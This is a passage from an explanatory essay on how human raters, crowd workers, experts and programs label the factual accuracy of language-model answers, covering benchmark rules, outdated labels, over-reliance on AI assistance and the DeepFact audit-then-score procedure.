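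Many of these splits arose because raters disagreed about how much they could infer. One claim was that the milt (the sperm sac) of Alaska pollock is processed into *mentaiko*, a spicy seasoned roe. The document described *mentaiko* as made from pollock roe but did not rule out milt. A rater who assumes that *mentaiko* can only be roe will call the claim refuted, while a more literal rater will say the document leaves it open. A rater following the cautious guidance that Thorne and colleagues gave for "Shakira is Canadian" would take the literal reading. Under the rule in JSFactCheckBench, the claim would be labelled refuted if even one rater judged it so.

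Requiring all three raters to agree on "unevaluable" keeps that category small and pushes borderline sentences into the others. If two raters think a sentence is an opinion and the third chooses "not enough information", the sentence becomes an unsettled claim and counts against the model in the 53.5% score. If 50 of the 559 unsettled claims were really unevaluable, excluding them would raise the score to 55.0%. The benefit of the rule is that a single rater can't remove an awkward claim from the score by calling it unevaluable.

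*VeriTrail* (2025) kept the majority label for 81% of claims. The author chose the label for the rest, for instance when raters had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions. This can correct an error that all the raters share, which no voting rule can do. But the result depends heavily on one person who knows what the study is meant to test.

### Ratings that expire

A firm verdict can also become wrong over time, even if no rater made a mistake. In an example from Niwa and colleagues, "Alice is the CEO of Company X" is judged as of January 2025, so the label may no longer fit once she leaves. Labels therefore need a reference time, so that later users can tell what date they apply to.

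In JSFactCheckBench, the reference time is the day the researchers collected the evidence, unless the claim names a time. In the published examples, it is 15 February 2026. The answers to 39 of the 85 questions (46%) can change. For 21 of these, such as "Does Apple Vision Pro have an F1 app?", the answer could change within days or months. The other 18 concern things that change more slowly, such as laws and official standards. The answer to the question about baking soda and cancer should stay the same.

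The models that wrote the answers, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2023 and 2024, so some of the 250 refuted claims may have been true when the models learned them but false by February 2026. A fact-checking program should still mark those claims as refuted, but a developer would want to separate them from invented claims, because a model with web search could correct the outdated ones fairly easily.

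Old labels are a common problem, and the newer a model's knowledge is, the more they can penalise it. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the stored answers in five popular test sets with information on the web in July 2025. Among time-sensitive questions, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers were out of date. One test set still listed China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" would lose a point. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the test set. The exact figures are uncertain because a program looked up the current answers, and it was right about 90% of the time when people checked it.

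A "not enough information" label can also become outdated. A ministry may publish the missing figure a month later, or a company may confirm a rumour. Recording the date lets later researchers see which labels need rechecking. They could start with the 21 fast-changing questions instead of paying to rate everything again.

### Wrong answers and wrong asides

So far every claim has counted equally. One model's answer included the false claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, and a user who believed it might hesitate in an emergency. Answers in the dataset contain about 11 claims on average, so if the other ten were true, this answer would have a factual precision of 91% even though it got the question wrong.

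Raters in JSFactCheckBench therefore also labelled each claim by its role. A *main* claim directly answers at least part of the question, such as "Calling an ambulance is generally free of charge". A *sub* claim adds related information, such as "Medical treatment at the receiving hospital may incur a fee". An *irrelevant* claim has no direct relation to the question or answer, such as "Fire engines in Japan are red". A main claim need not be correct, and "I do not know" also counts as one if the question is about Japan's capital. The majority label determined each claim's role.

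| | Main | Sub | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 483 | 1,250 | 180 |
| Supported, as a share of settled claims | 78% | 78% | 87% |
| Unsettled, as a share of checkable claims | 30% | 30% | 54% |

Main and sub claims were about equally accurate, so giving main claims more weight would barely change the overall score, but it would matter a great deal for individual answers. For example, if main claims made up half the score and the false claim was the ambulance answer's only main claim, that answer would get 50%. But there is no obvious reason to give main claims half the score rather than a third or three quarters.

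Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much a wrong central fact lowers a long answer's score when every claim counts equally. They had a language model change the key fact in answers to questions such as which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example from Apache to Sioux. On questions with a single answer, this lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When the score included only claims that a model had labelled "vital", it fell from 72.8% to 48.7%. Programs made the changes, chose the vital claims and checked them, so the experiment doesn't show whether human raters would choose the same claims.

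Scoring vital claims separately did not help when the model left out the key fact instead of changing it. The score stayed at about 72%, since a missing claim can't be false. Detecting omissions requires a list of what a good answer should contain. Importance is also harder to judge for open-ended requests. Wanner and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their birthplace in a biography.

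For direct questions, the simplest approach is to report main claims separately, which avoids having to choose weights. Niwa and colleagues did this when they tested six language models as fact-checkers against the human labels. With a full web page as evidence, all six were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on main claims than on sub claims, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy at 74.6%, but three other models were within half a point of it. Those three scored between 69.7% and 71.0% on main claims, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 67.0%.

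## Crowd raters checking Gemini's sentences

Niwa and colleagues judged programs against human labels. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind measured how often ordinary raters label correctly. They then tested whether a program could help those raters, and how much of its output they should see.

### The sentences and the raters

The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters judged one sentence at a time but could read the whole answer, and often needed to. In one illustrative example, about why some lakes are green, the sentence to rate is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae". Only the sentence before it names the elements, phosphorus and nitrogen.

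Three raters from a pool trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate", and their majority verdict became the gold label. If any rater thought a sentence contained nothing to check, the researchers discarded it.

The raters being tested came from Prolific, where Malaviya and colleagues had found their experts. In this study, the researchers selected people for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. Raters took a short tutorial, had to answer every quiz question correctly, and spent the rest of a paid hour rating, with instructions to put quality before quantity. They averaged about 25 ratings an hour, or 2.4 minutes each. The ExpertQA experts took the same time per claim but had more to judge about each one. The researchers had recruited for 800 hours, enough for nearly five minutes on each of the roughly 10,200 ratings, so some of that time presumably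 went on the tutorial or was never used.

### Six labels reduced to two

Raters had six labels, but the gold labels had only two values. To score the raters, the researchers converted their labels as follows:

| Rater's label | Converted to | Scored as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | If the gold label is "accurate" |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | If the gold label is "inaccurate" |
| Unsupported | Inaccurate | If the gold label is "inaccurate" |
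| Disputed | Inaccurate | If the gold label is "inaccurate" |
| Doesn't require attribution | Inaccurate | If the gold label is "inaccurate" |
| Can't confidently assess | Rater error | Never |

Oddly, under the fifth row, a rater who labels a false sentence as making no claim gets credit for spotting the falsehood. An appendix describes the rule differently and always counts this label as a mistake. That is fairer, because the trained raters had found something to check in every remaining sentence.

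The "unsupported" label is more of a problem because it overlaps with "accurate". According to the instructions, a sentence was accurate if all its claims were, and a claim was accurate if "no reputable contradictory evidence exists". By that definition, the story about George Harrison humming a tune on the train is accurate, because nothing contradicts it. But nothing supports it either, so "unsupported" seems at least as good a label. Two raters could read the same pages, draw the same conclusion and choose different labels, and the analysis would count one as right and the other as wrong.

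### Advice that is "reasonable and widely held"

The rule that a recommendation or opinion is accurate if it is reasonable and widely held gives raters something they can look up. For example, a quick search shows that many people recommend waiting half an hour after a meal before swimming, whereas establishing whether they are right would take far longer than two minutes. The advice would pass because it is common and sounds sensible, even though there is little evidence that swimming after a meal is dangerous. The word "reasonable" is meant to exclude bad advice that many people repeat. However, a rater with no medical knowledge may well judge how reasonable the advice is by how many websites give it, and would then be checking only whether it is widely held.

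As with the instruction about kidney beans, a careful rater would also check the claim behind the advice. Many people would recommend "Take vitamin C to prevent colds", but good trials have found that it doesn't prevent colds in most people. The recommendation then fails, because every claim in a sentence has to be accurate.

Some of the hardest cases probably never reached the crowd raters. A piece of advice dropped out of the set if one of the three trained raters thought it needed no checking. The accuracy figures below are therefore a poor guide to how well crowd raters judge advice in general.

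### What raters do when they shouldn't skip

A rater who could not understand a sentence or judge its factuality could press a skip button or choose "can't confidently assess". Raters were instructed to try to avoid both options.

Such an instruction can make raters look better than they are. Suppose a rater can assess 90 of 100 sentences and labels 80% of those correctly. If she admits that she can't assess the other ten, her accuracy across all 100 is 72%. If she tosses a coin for each of them, it rises to about 77%. Guesses also distort a model's factuality score if raters tend to guess the same way. If she labels all ten accurate, the model gets full credit for sentences that nobody has verified, and readers can't tell this from the score.

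In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, people who first answered "don't know" and were then asked for their best guess did no better than chance. Fact-checkers may do slightly better when they guess, because they have just read several web pages rather than answering from memory.

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, looked for a way to make honest skipping worthwhile. They observed that crowd workers usually earn more by completing more questions, so they answer even when unsure. Their alternative is a bonus that depends on a few hidden test questions with known answers. The researcher sets a threshold *T*, the confidence above which a worker should answer. A correct answer to a test question multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. For a worker who is right with probability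 *p*, answering therefore multiplies the expected bonus by

*p* × (1/*T*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*/*T*

Answering raises a worker's expected bonus only if *p* is greater than *T*. If *T* is 0.75, a worker who is 60% sure is better off skipping, because answering would lose them a fifth of the bonus on average.

Shah and Zhou tested this on nine tasks involving images, text and speech, with 35 workers for each version of each task. Workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than under ordinary pay, at a similar cost. The improvement usually remained after majority voting, even though skipping left fewer answers to count, and in many cases the error rate fell by half or more. The questions, such as whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge, had definite answers. Fact-checking questions are often less clear-cut, so the gains might be smaller.

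There are still good reasons to discourage skipping. *Millionaire* (2018) reports that when workers could skip difficult speech clips, most did, and answered only a few easy ones. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) notes that researchers must also pay for honest "unsure" answers, so the same budget buys fewer labels. In a factuality study, raters may most want to skip the sentences where the model is most likely to be wrong.

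The DeepMind researchers paid raters by the hour, which gave the raters less reason to rush than if they had been paid per task. The researchers also asked raters how confident they were in each label, from "not at all" to "completely", but left these answers out of the analysis. Reporting accuracy separately for the "not at all confident" labels would have shown how often raters guessed and how often their guesses were right, while still requiring them to label the hard sentences.

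### One rater, five raters and a program

The researchers compared the crowd raters with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that they had trained to check facts with a search engine.

| Source of the label | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One crowd rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowd raters | 80.6% |
| Program | 87.7% |
| Program, with the crowd majority on the 280 sentences where it was least confident | 89.3% |

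A single crowd rater judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly, and that error rate is high enough to obscure a difference between two models. The figure may also overstate the raters' skill. If three quarters of the sentences were accurate, someone who marked every sentence accurate without reading it would do just as well.

Each sentence received 5.32 ratings on average, and a tie counted as "inaccurate". Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. If five such raters made their mistakes independently, their majority should be right about 90% of the time. The vote probably fell short of this because many raters misjudged the same sentences. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half of the sentences and 55% of the time on the other half. Their average is still 75%, but a vote of five is right on nearly all of the easy sentences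 and only 59% of the hard ones, or about 80% overall. Adding more raters does little for a sentence on which most people find the same misleading page.

The best result came from combining the program's ratings with the crowd's. The researchers ran the program 50 times on each sentence and discarded the outputs that broke its format rules, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the program's rating and the share of outputs that agreed with it as the program's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 61%. They kept the program's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the crowd's majority label otherwise.

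This sent 280 sentences, or 15% of the set, to people. On those, the crowd majority was right 71.3% of the time and the program 60.5%. On the other 1,638 sentences, the program was right about 92% of the time and the crowd about 82%, as calculated from the published figures. Both were less accurate on the 280 sentences than on the rest, but the program's accuracy fell by 32 points and the crowd's by only 11, which is why handing those sentences to people helped.

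The gain is small: 10.8 points on 280 sentences is about 30 sentences. It was statistically significant, but the researchers chose the 62% threshold using results on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate set for tuning. On new sentences, the best threshold might be different and the gain smaller. However, a range of thresholds beat the program alone, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

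### Showing raters the program's work

A program that is right only 60.5% of the time may still find useful web pages. The researchers therefore tested whether its output could help people with the 280 difficult sentences.

The program works much like SAFE, but it also selects word-for-word quotations as evidence and writes out its reasoning about each claim before it gives a verdict. The researchers could show or hide each of these parts and the confidence figure. They ran ten versions of the task with separate groups of raters. One version gave raters no help, and the other nine gave them various combinations. In a "debate" version, raters saw two complete outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and the other with the case that it was inaccurate.

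| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the program was right | Where the program was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

These are accuracies for single ratings, and the 45% is calculated from the other figures. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did very well when the program was right, but when it was wrong they did much worse than raters without help, and worse than chance. This is over-reliance, meaning that people accept a program's advice when they would have done better without it. It happened even though the screen warned raters in several places that the information could be misleading. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same danger, that raters "spoon-fed" a persuasive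 explanation might always defer to the program.

Raters also followed the program's errors when they saw only its verdict and confidence. When they saw the verdict alone, the harm was not statistically significant. Debate and plain search results neither misled nor helped raters. Debate gave the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, perhaps because raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest version.

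Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. This makes sense because selected quotations save a hurried rater much of the searching, but the rater still has to compare them with the sentence and reach a verdict. The quotations may also be sound even when the program has drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

The statistics are less decisive than the explanation. The p-value was 0.023, but with nine forms of help compared against one baseline, at least one result that strong would occur by chance up to about one time in five. Evidence did significantly better than two of the other forms, debate and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the remaining six. The size of the gain is also slightly uncertain because one chart's caption gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%.

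*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found less harm from explanations. In the study, 208 people from Prolific each saw eight claims, along with a program's verdict on each claim and how certain the program was. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation, and everyone could open two evidence documents. When the program was wrong, people accepted its verdict 36% of the time, and the groups with explanations did not differ significantly from the group without.

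The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Warren and colleagues showed every participant the verdict, so their experiment couldn't test whether the verdict itself misled people. Participants could also choose "do more research" instead of accepting the verdict, whereas the DeepMind raters were supposed to avoid the equivalent option. Explanations did reduce the share of participants who opened every document, from 83% without one to 55% and 57% in the groups that had one.

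In Warren and colleagues' first trial sessions, which had no time limit, people concentrated on the evidence and paid little attention to the program. To get them to engage with it, the researchers limited them to five minutes per claim and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the program's prediction. People then focused more on the program. Only five people took part in these trials, and the time limit and the question changed at the same time, but it seems plausible that a rater short of time will rely on a ready-made verdict.

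### Practice caught up with the program

To test whether evidence would improve the combined system, the DeepMind researchers reran that version, opened it to all previous participants, and collected an average of 6.42 ratings per sentence. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual ratings were now right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 84.5%. Using the majority votes for these sentences and the program's verdicts for the rest raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, from 89.3% when the crowd had no help.

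Evidence may not account for all of that two-point gain. The 91.3% came from raters who had already practised the task, and each sentence received about one more vote.

A later round compared experienced raters with and without help, and the benefit of evidence disappeared. Without help, single ratings were right 74.1% of the time on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3% and about as accurate as the less experienced raters had been with evidence. Using the best threshold for this round, the combined system reached 90.7% with evidence and 90.4% without. Showing raters everything, including the verdicts and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%.

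The obvious explanation is that raters had learned how to search and what to look for, so the program's quotations no longer saved them much work. The raters who came back may also have been more motivated or more skilled. They seem to have worked more slowly too, completing 13 to 15 ratings an hour in the later rounds, most of which were assisted, instead of 25. If the extra time made the difference, giving raters longer would be a simpler improvement than building an assistant.

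Paying raters for accuracy had less effect. In a separate test, raters who were right at least 80% of the time received a bonus equal to an hour's pay. Accuracy among raters working without assistance rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be due to chance, although it rose from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the program got wrong. Even with the bonus, raters who saw the program's reasoning and verdicts followed its mistakes.

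### Gold labels from other people

These accuracies all measure agreement with labels that also came from human raters. The researchers reviewed some of these gold labels themselves and found them very accurate. The trained raters were better prepared than the crowd, and a vote of three corrects some mistakes. But they still relied on searching the web, and several of them may have misjudged the same hard sentences, as the crowd did.

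Gold label errors matter most for the 280 difficult sentences. If the trained raters were wrong about a tenth of these, 28 gold labels would be wrong, nearly as many as the 30 sentences by which the crowd beat the program. If the crowd often made the same mistakes as the trained raters, those mistakes would count as correct answers, and the program would be marked wrong wherever it avoided them. The program's real accuracy would then be higher than 60.5%, and the benefit of handing sentences to people would be smaller. Gold label errors could also inflate the program's score, because it learned from examples written by human fact-checkers and may have picked up some of their mistakes.

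When specialists reviewed cases in which a program disagreed with the ExpertQA labels, they usually rejected the human label. A similar review would be feasible here, since the program disagreed with the gold label on about 236 sentences, which specialists could recheck in about 80 hours at 20 minutes each. The specialists would need not to know which verdict came from the program. They would also need to recheck some of the sentences on which the program and the gold label agreed, since both could be wrong.

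## Specialists checking long research reports

The trained raters in the DeepMind study were generalists checking answers to ordinary users. AI research agents, which search the web and read papers, write reports that are harder to check and can contain hundreds of technical claims. DeepFact (Huang et al., Duke University and Amazon, March 2026) tested whether specialists can label such claims reliably.

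The researchers first tried checking the reports themselves, and some claims took them hours because the evidence was scattered across several papers. Even a small gap in expertise slowed them down and led to more mistakes. For example, someone who trained language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report about models that retrieve documents before answering. Concentration also dropped over long sessions. Adding a second rater helped less than they had hoped, because a rater from a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first, which increased agreement but not accuracy.

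### Reports on the experts' own questions

For the main study, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. They chose students over professors because the professors in their trials often knew less about the fine details of recent work. Each student wrote six research questions on topics in which they had published as first author. Three AI systems wrote two reports each, and the student chose the one from each system that they felt most confident about checking. The students checked 15 reports in all, three each, so there were probably only five students.

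The reports were too long to check in full, so the experts rated about 40 sentences from each. The selection favoured sentences that were central to the report's argument or that a program had flagged as doubtful. In the final labels, 27% of the sentences taken unaltered from the reports were unsupported. The share across whole reports was probably lower because of how the sentences were selected.

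The finished benchmark has 944 claims, each a full sentence. The outside experts checked 621 of these, and the researchers themselves checked the other 323, which came from five computer science reports. The work took over 400 expert-hours, including later rounds of review, or about 25 minutes per claim. That is ten times as long as the experts in ExpertQA spent on each claim.

Other specialists have worked much faster when given the evidence. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators with master's degrees in computer science checked about 8,800 actions and claims, using a record of the agent's steps and the accompanying web pages. They spent 10 to 20 seconds on each, and their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), experts spent about six minutes comparing each fact with one long text, such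 as a systematic review of medical trials. They agreed on only 69% of 129 facts, with a kappa of 0.52, and a third doctor settled the disagreements. The DeepFact experts also had to find the relevant literature, which probably accounts for much of the extra time.

### One bad part decides the sentence

Experts chose from four labels:

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | Sources back every factual part of the sentence, and no equally credible source contradicts any part |
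| Contradictory | A reliable source refutes at least one part, and no equally strong source supports that part |
| Inconclusive | No part is refuted, but at least one lacks good evidence, or the evidence conflicts |
| None | The sentence has nothing to verify, as with headings, research questions, opinions and plans |

A single bad part therefore determines the label for the whole sentence. For example, one sentence said that the developers of a research agent had tested it on "multi-hop" question sets, which require combining several facts, and named Natural Questions as one of them. The developers had used Natural Questions, but its questions usually need only one fact, so the expert labelled the whole sentence contradictory.

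This rule makes long sentences hard to get right. If a sentence has four factual parts, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the whole sentence has an 81% chance of being true (0.95⁴).

The experts checked claims against the wider literature, not only the source the report cited. For example, one report stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to grade long texts. The cited paper described an earlier study that way, but the expert looked up that study, found that it had used existing language models as graders, and labelled the sentence contradictory.

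The line between "inconclusive" and "none" is less clear. One expert checked a report's claim that reinforcement learning is "the most promising approach" to scheduling projects under uncertainty, found no recent review that established this, and chose "inconclusive". Another expert could reasonably have called the claim an opinion and chosen "none", which would have left it out of the score.

### Test claims with known answers

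Only one expert rated each report, so Huang and colleagues could not use agreement between raters to measure reliability. Agreement would have been an imperfect measure anyway, since two experts can overlook the same paper.

Instead, Huang and colleagues hid 143 test claims with known answers among the 621. They made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence from a report, following patterns they had seen in their pilot. In one sentence, they swapped the names of two studies, so that each finding was attributed to the wrong study. In another, they changed "about one" antibiotic resistance gene "per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one per 300. In a third, they changed perseverance from one of the factors associated with better listening scores in language learners to the primary factor.

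The other 23 test claims were true. For these, the researchers chose narrow statements with a citation, such as a specific statistic. A program checked each statement against its source, and then a person did. Preparing the altered claims and the true ones didn't require much specialist knowledge, because the researchers only had to confirm that a change made a sentence wrong or that a source supported a statement.

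Working alone, the experts labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly. They knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. The answer key also seems sound, because when Huang and colleagues later showed the experts the test claims and how the team had made them, the experts agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

The 60.8% score mainly measures how often experts catch planted errors, and is a poor measure of how well they recognise true claims, because 120 of the 143 test claims were false. An expert who marked every claim unsupported without reading it would have scored 84%.

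A score of 60.8% means 87 right answers and 56 wrong ones. The specialists therefore missed between 33 (28%) and 56 (47%) of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 true claims they got wrong. Even the lower figure is poor for people checking reports on their own questions.

The experts' accuracy on ordinary sentences could be quite different from their accuracy on the test claims. Huang and colleagues don't report separate scores for true and false test claims, so the table shows two hypothetical experts who would both score 60.8% overall. The last column assumes that 27% of ordinary sentences are unsupported and that ordinary sentences are as hard to judge as the test claims.

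| | True test claims recognised | Planted errors caught | Test score | Accuracy on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting expert | 22 of 23 | 65 of 120 | 60.8% | 84% |
| Even-handed expert | 14 of 23 | 73 of 120 | 60.8% | 61% |

People usually seem to read more like the trusting expert, since a tired reader is more likely to overlook an error than to invent one. If so, the experts' labels on ordinary sentences were much better than 60.8% suggests, but the experts would still have missed nearly half of the errors.

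### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues concluded that a benchmark should not treat experts' first labels as final. Their alternative, audit-then-score, lets a program challenge the labels before anyone uses them to score it:

1. Experts label each claim and give their reasons. This is the first version of the benchmark.
2. A program, called the challenger, checks the same claims.
3. Wherever the program reaches a different verdict, it submits that verdict with its evidence.
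4. An auditor compares the program's case with the existing one, and accepts the change only if the program's evidence or reasoning is stronger.
5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark.
6. The researchers score the program against the new version.

Suppose a program disagrees with 30 of 100 labels, so it scores 70% on the old version. If the auditor accepts 18 of its 30 challenges, it scores 88% on the new version. The ordinary method would have left the score at 70% by counting those 18 correct judgments as errors.

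However, the procedure can only raise the challenger's score, because an accepted challenge turns a disagreement into an agreement and a rejected one changes nothing. If the program and the expert make the same mistake, there is no challenge, so the mistake stays in the benchmark and the program's answer is scored as correct.

In the study, the experts audited their own labels over three rounds, each time with a stronger program as the challenger. The first was SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent. The second and third were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built for this task. It reads the whole report for context, finds and summarises relevant documents, then checks each document for details that the summary may have left out. The experts did not know how good each program was, and were told that both the programs and their own earlier labels contained mistakes.

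| Round | Challenger | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Test claims right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The three audits together took about half as long as the first round of labelling. There were fewer disputes each time, and the experts settled them faster. By the third audit, they spent about 30% as long on each disputed claim as they had on each claim at the start. They knew the reports better by then, and the program had already gathered evidence. They may also have become quicker to accept its verdicts.

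In a simulation using the recorded decisions, auditing a random three quarters of the disputes in each round led to nearly the same final result (89.5%), while auditing a quarter led to 76.2%. The researchers also tried accepting a change only if a second program agreed with the expert. This ended at 90.2%, one test claim fewer than the experts achieved by themselves.

### Learning from the program

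Huang and colleagues also published a breakdown of how the experts' answers changed. Its totals match the rise from 60.8% to 80.4%, so it must describe only the first audit.

| Expert's first label | Program | Expert's label after the audit | Share of test claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
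| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The program was right and the expert wrong on 40 claims, and the expert changed to the correct label on 32 of them, or 22.4% of all test claims. On another 23 claims the expert was right and the program wrong, and the expert gave up the correct label on only four, or 2.8% of all test claims.

The experts were misled by the program's mistakes far less than the crowd raters who saw a program's reasoning about Gemini's sentences. They knew the subject and had already reached their own verdict, and either could have helped. After the audit, they were also more accurate than the program, which was right on about 73% of the test claims.

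In the version published in July 2026, Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are better as auditors than as one-shot labellers. The results support a narrower claim, that experts label better after they see a program's evidence and look again. The experts saw the same claims up to four times, and no comparison group rechecked the claims without a program. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more time, or from noticing a swapped name on a second reading.

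Because 84% of the test claims were false, anything that made the experts more suspicious would have raised their score, even if they also started rejecting true claims. Suspicion alone can't explain their final score of 90.9%, because rejecting every claim would have scored only 84%. The final score represents 130 right answers, which must include at least 107 of the 120 planted errors but could include as few as 10 of the 23 true claims. The experts clearly became much better at catching errors, but the published scores don't show whether they became any better at recognising true claims.

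### Disputing older labels

Huang and colleagues also ran DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets and investigated the cases in which it disagreed with the human labels.

| Dataset | Claims tested | Disagreements | What the re-check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 (45%) | 14 had nothing to verify. Experts re-rated 30 of the rest and sided with the program on 28 |
| SciFact | 188 | 29 (15%) | In 12, the evidence did not justify the label. Of the other 17, experts sided with the program on 4 and the label on 6, and could not settle 7 |
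| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 (18%) | The researchers put 32 down to problems with the labels |

The ExpertQA result is the most striking because the original raters, who were experts, had expressed no doubt about the claims in the sample. They had called 100 of them "definitely correct" and 100 "definitely incorrect". One expert had accepted the claim that an in-memory database "does not persist data on disk". Many such databases can save their data to disk, and the new rater rejected the claim.

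The new raters saw neither the original label nor the program's verdict, which makes this a fairly strong test. However, they could use language models, and may sometimes have relied on the same sources and reasoning as the program. If the sample of 30 is typical, they would have sided with the program on about 71 of the 76 disputed claims that could be verified, meaning roughly 35% of the 200 firm labels were wrong. The rate for ExpertQA as a whole could be very different, because the set of 200 gave equal weight to the two labels, and "definitely incorrect" was much rarer in the full dataset.

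*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) presents SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts of research papers. Raters, who included life science students, judged whether the abstract supported or refuted the claim. On 232 pairs that they labelled twice, kappa was 0.75. Wadden and colleagues avoided judging whether a claim was true in general, because that would require a team of experts to review all the evidence. DeepFact-Eval searched the wider literature, so some of its disagreements with SciFact came from answering a different question.

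One claim was that ADHD medications do not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and the abstract supported it. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim, partly because a 2024 study found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease with longer use. The SciFact raters could not have known about this study, which was published four years after their dataset. The study also covers a broader range of conditions, so it doesn't necessarily refute the claim about serious events.

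Other SciFact labels do seem wrong even by the dataset's own rules. Raters marked the claim "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The abstract reported no convincing association for common variants of this gene. But it also estimated that carriers of a rare mutation had more than twice the odds of breast cancer, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

After the re-check, Huang and colleagues raised the program's estimated accuracy on SciFact from 84.6% to 94.7%. The higher figure gives the program credit for all 12 cases in which the evidence did not justify the label. It also assumes that experts would have agreed with the program on 40% of the other 17, because they had agreed with it on four of the ten they could settle. But a label without good evidence may still be right. If the program gets credit only for the four cases that experts decided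 in its favour, its accuracy is 86.7%.

The third dataset is *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023). Ten researchers and students familiar with fact-checking worked in pairs on 94 ChatGPT answers, most of them selected because they were likely to contain errors. The raters discussed disagreements until they agreed, with help from a third rater, and discarded cases they could not resolve. Each answer took 15 to 30 minutes, or about two to four minutes per claim.

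Some of their labels were still plainly wrong, such as "false" for the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy. Others depended on how the claim was interpreted. For example, they accepted that Lawson was founded in 1975, which is true of the Japanese convenience store company, but the brand began with an American dairy shop in 1939.

This re-check is the weakest of the three, because Huang and colleagues judged the disputes over their own program themselves. They also counted the dataset's "partially supported" claims as true, although their own rule treats a sentence as unsupported if any part lacks support. This difference could have caused some of the disagreements even if neither side made a mistake. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent, because if 32 of the 36 disagreements were due to the labels, the program's corrected accuracy would be 98%,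 but they report 93.0%.

In all three datasets, they re-checked only the disagreements, so they could not find wrong labels that the program agreed with. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) provides other evidence that errors in fact-checking datasets are common enough to matter. In the collection of 1,749 items it describes, 6.7% of the labels were wrong and a further 9.1% of the items were ambiguous. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of the models.

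### Labels that drift towards the program

If programs keep proposing changes to the labels, the labels may come to reflect how those programs search and reason. Later programs that work similarly would then score well even when wrong.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, showed how this can happen in a different kind of task. They had 410 crowd workers label quotes from community discussions by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy. Some workers saw labels suggested by a language model and adopted many of them. When the researchers used these workers' labels to score the language model, its score rose significantly. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but the workers generally felt more confident.

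Research claims leave less room for interpretation than the themes of a conversation. The DeepFact experts had also labelled every claim on their own before seeing a suggestion, and they could check the evidence that came with each suggestion. The effect should therefore be smaller, but could still matter for borderline labels such as "inconclusive".

It could also have helped DeepFact-Eval. With GPT-4.1, the program scored 83.4% on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival. But it had been the challenger in the second audit and, with GPT-5, in the third, so it had proposed some of the labels itself. This probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because SmolAgents had also been a challenger and scored only 68.8%. No rival beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden test claims either, and no program influenced those answers.

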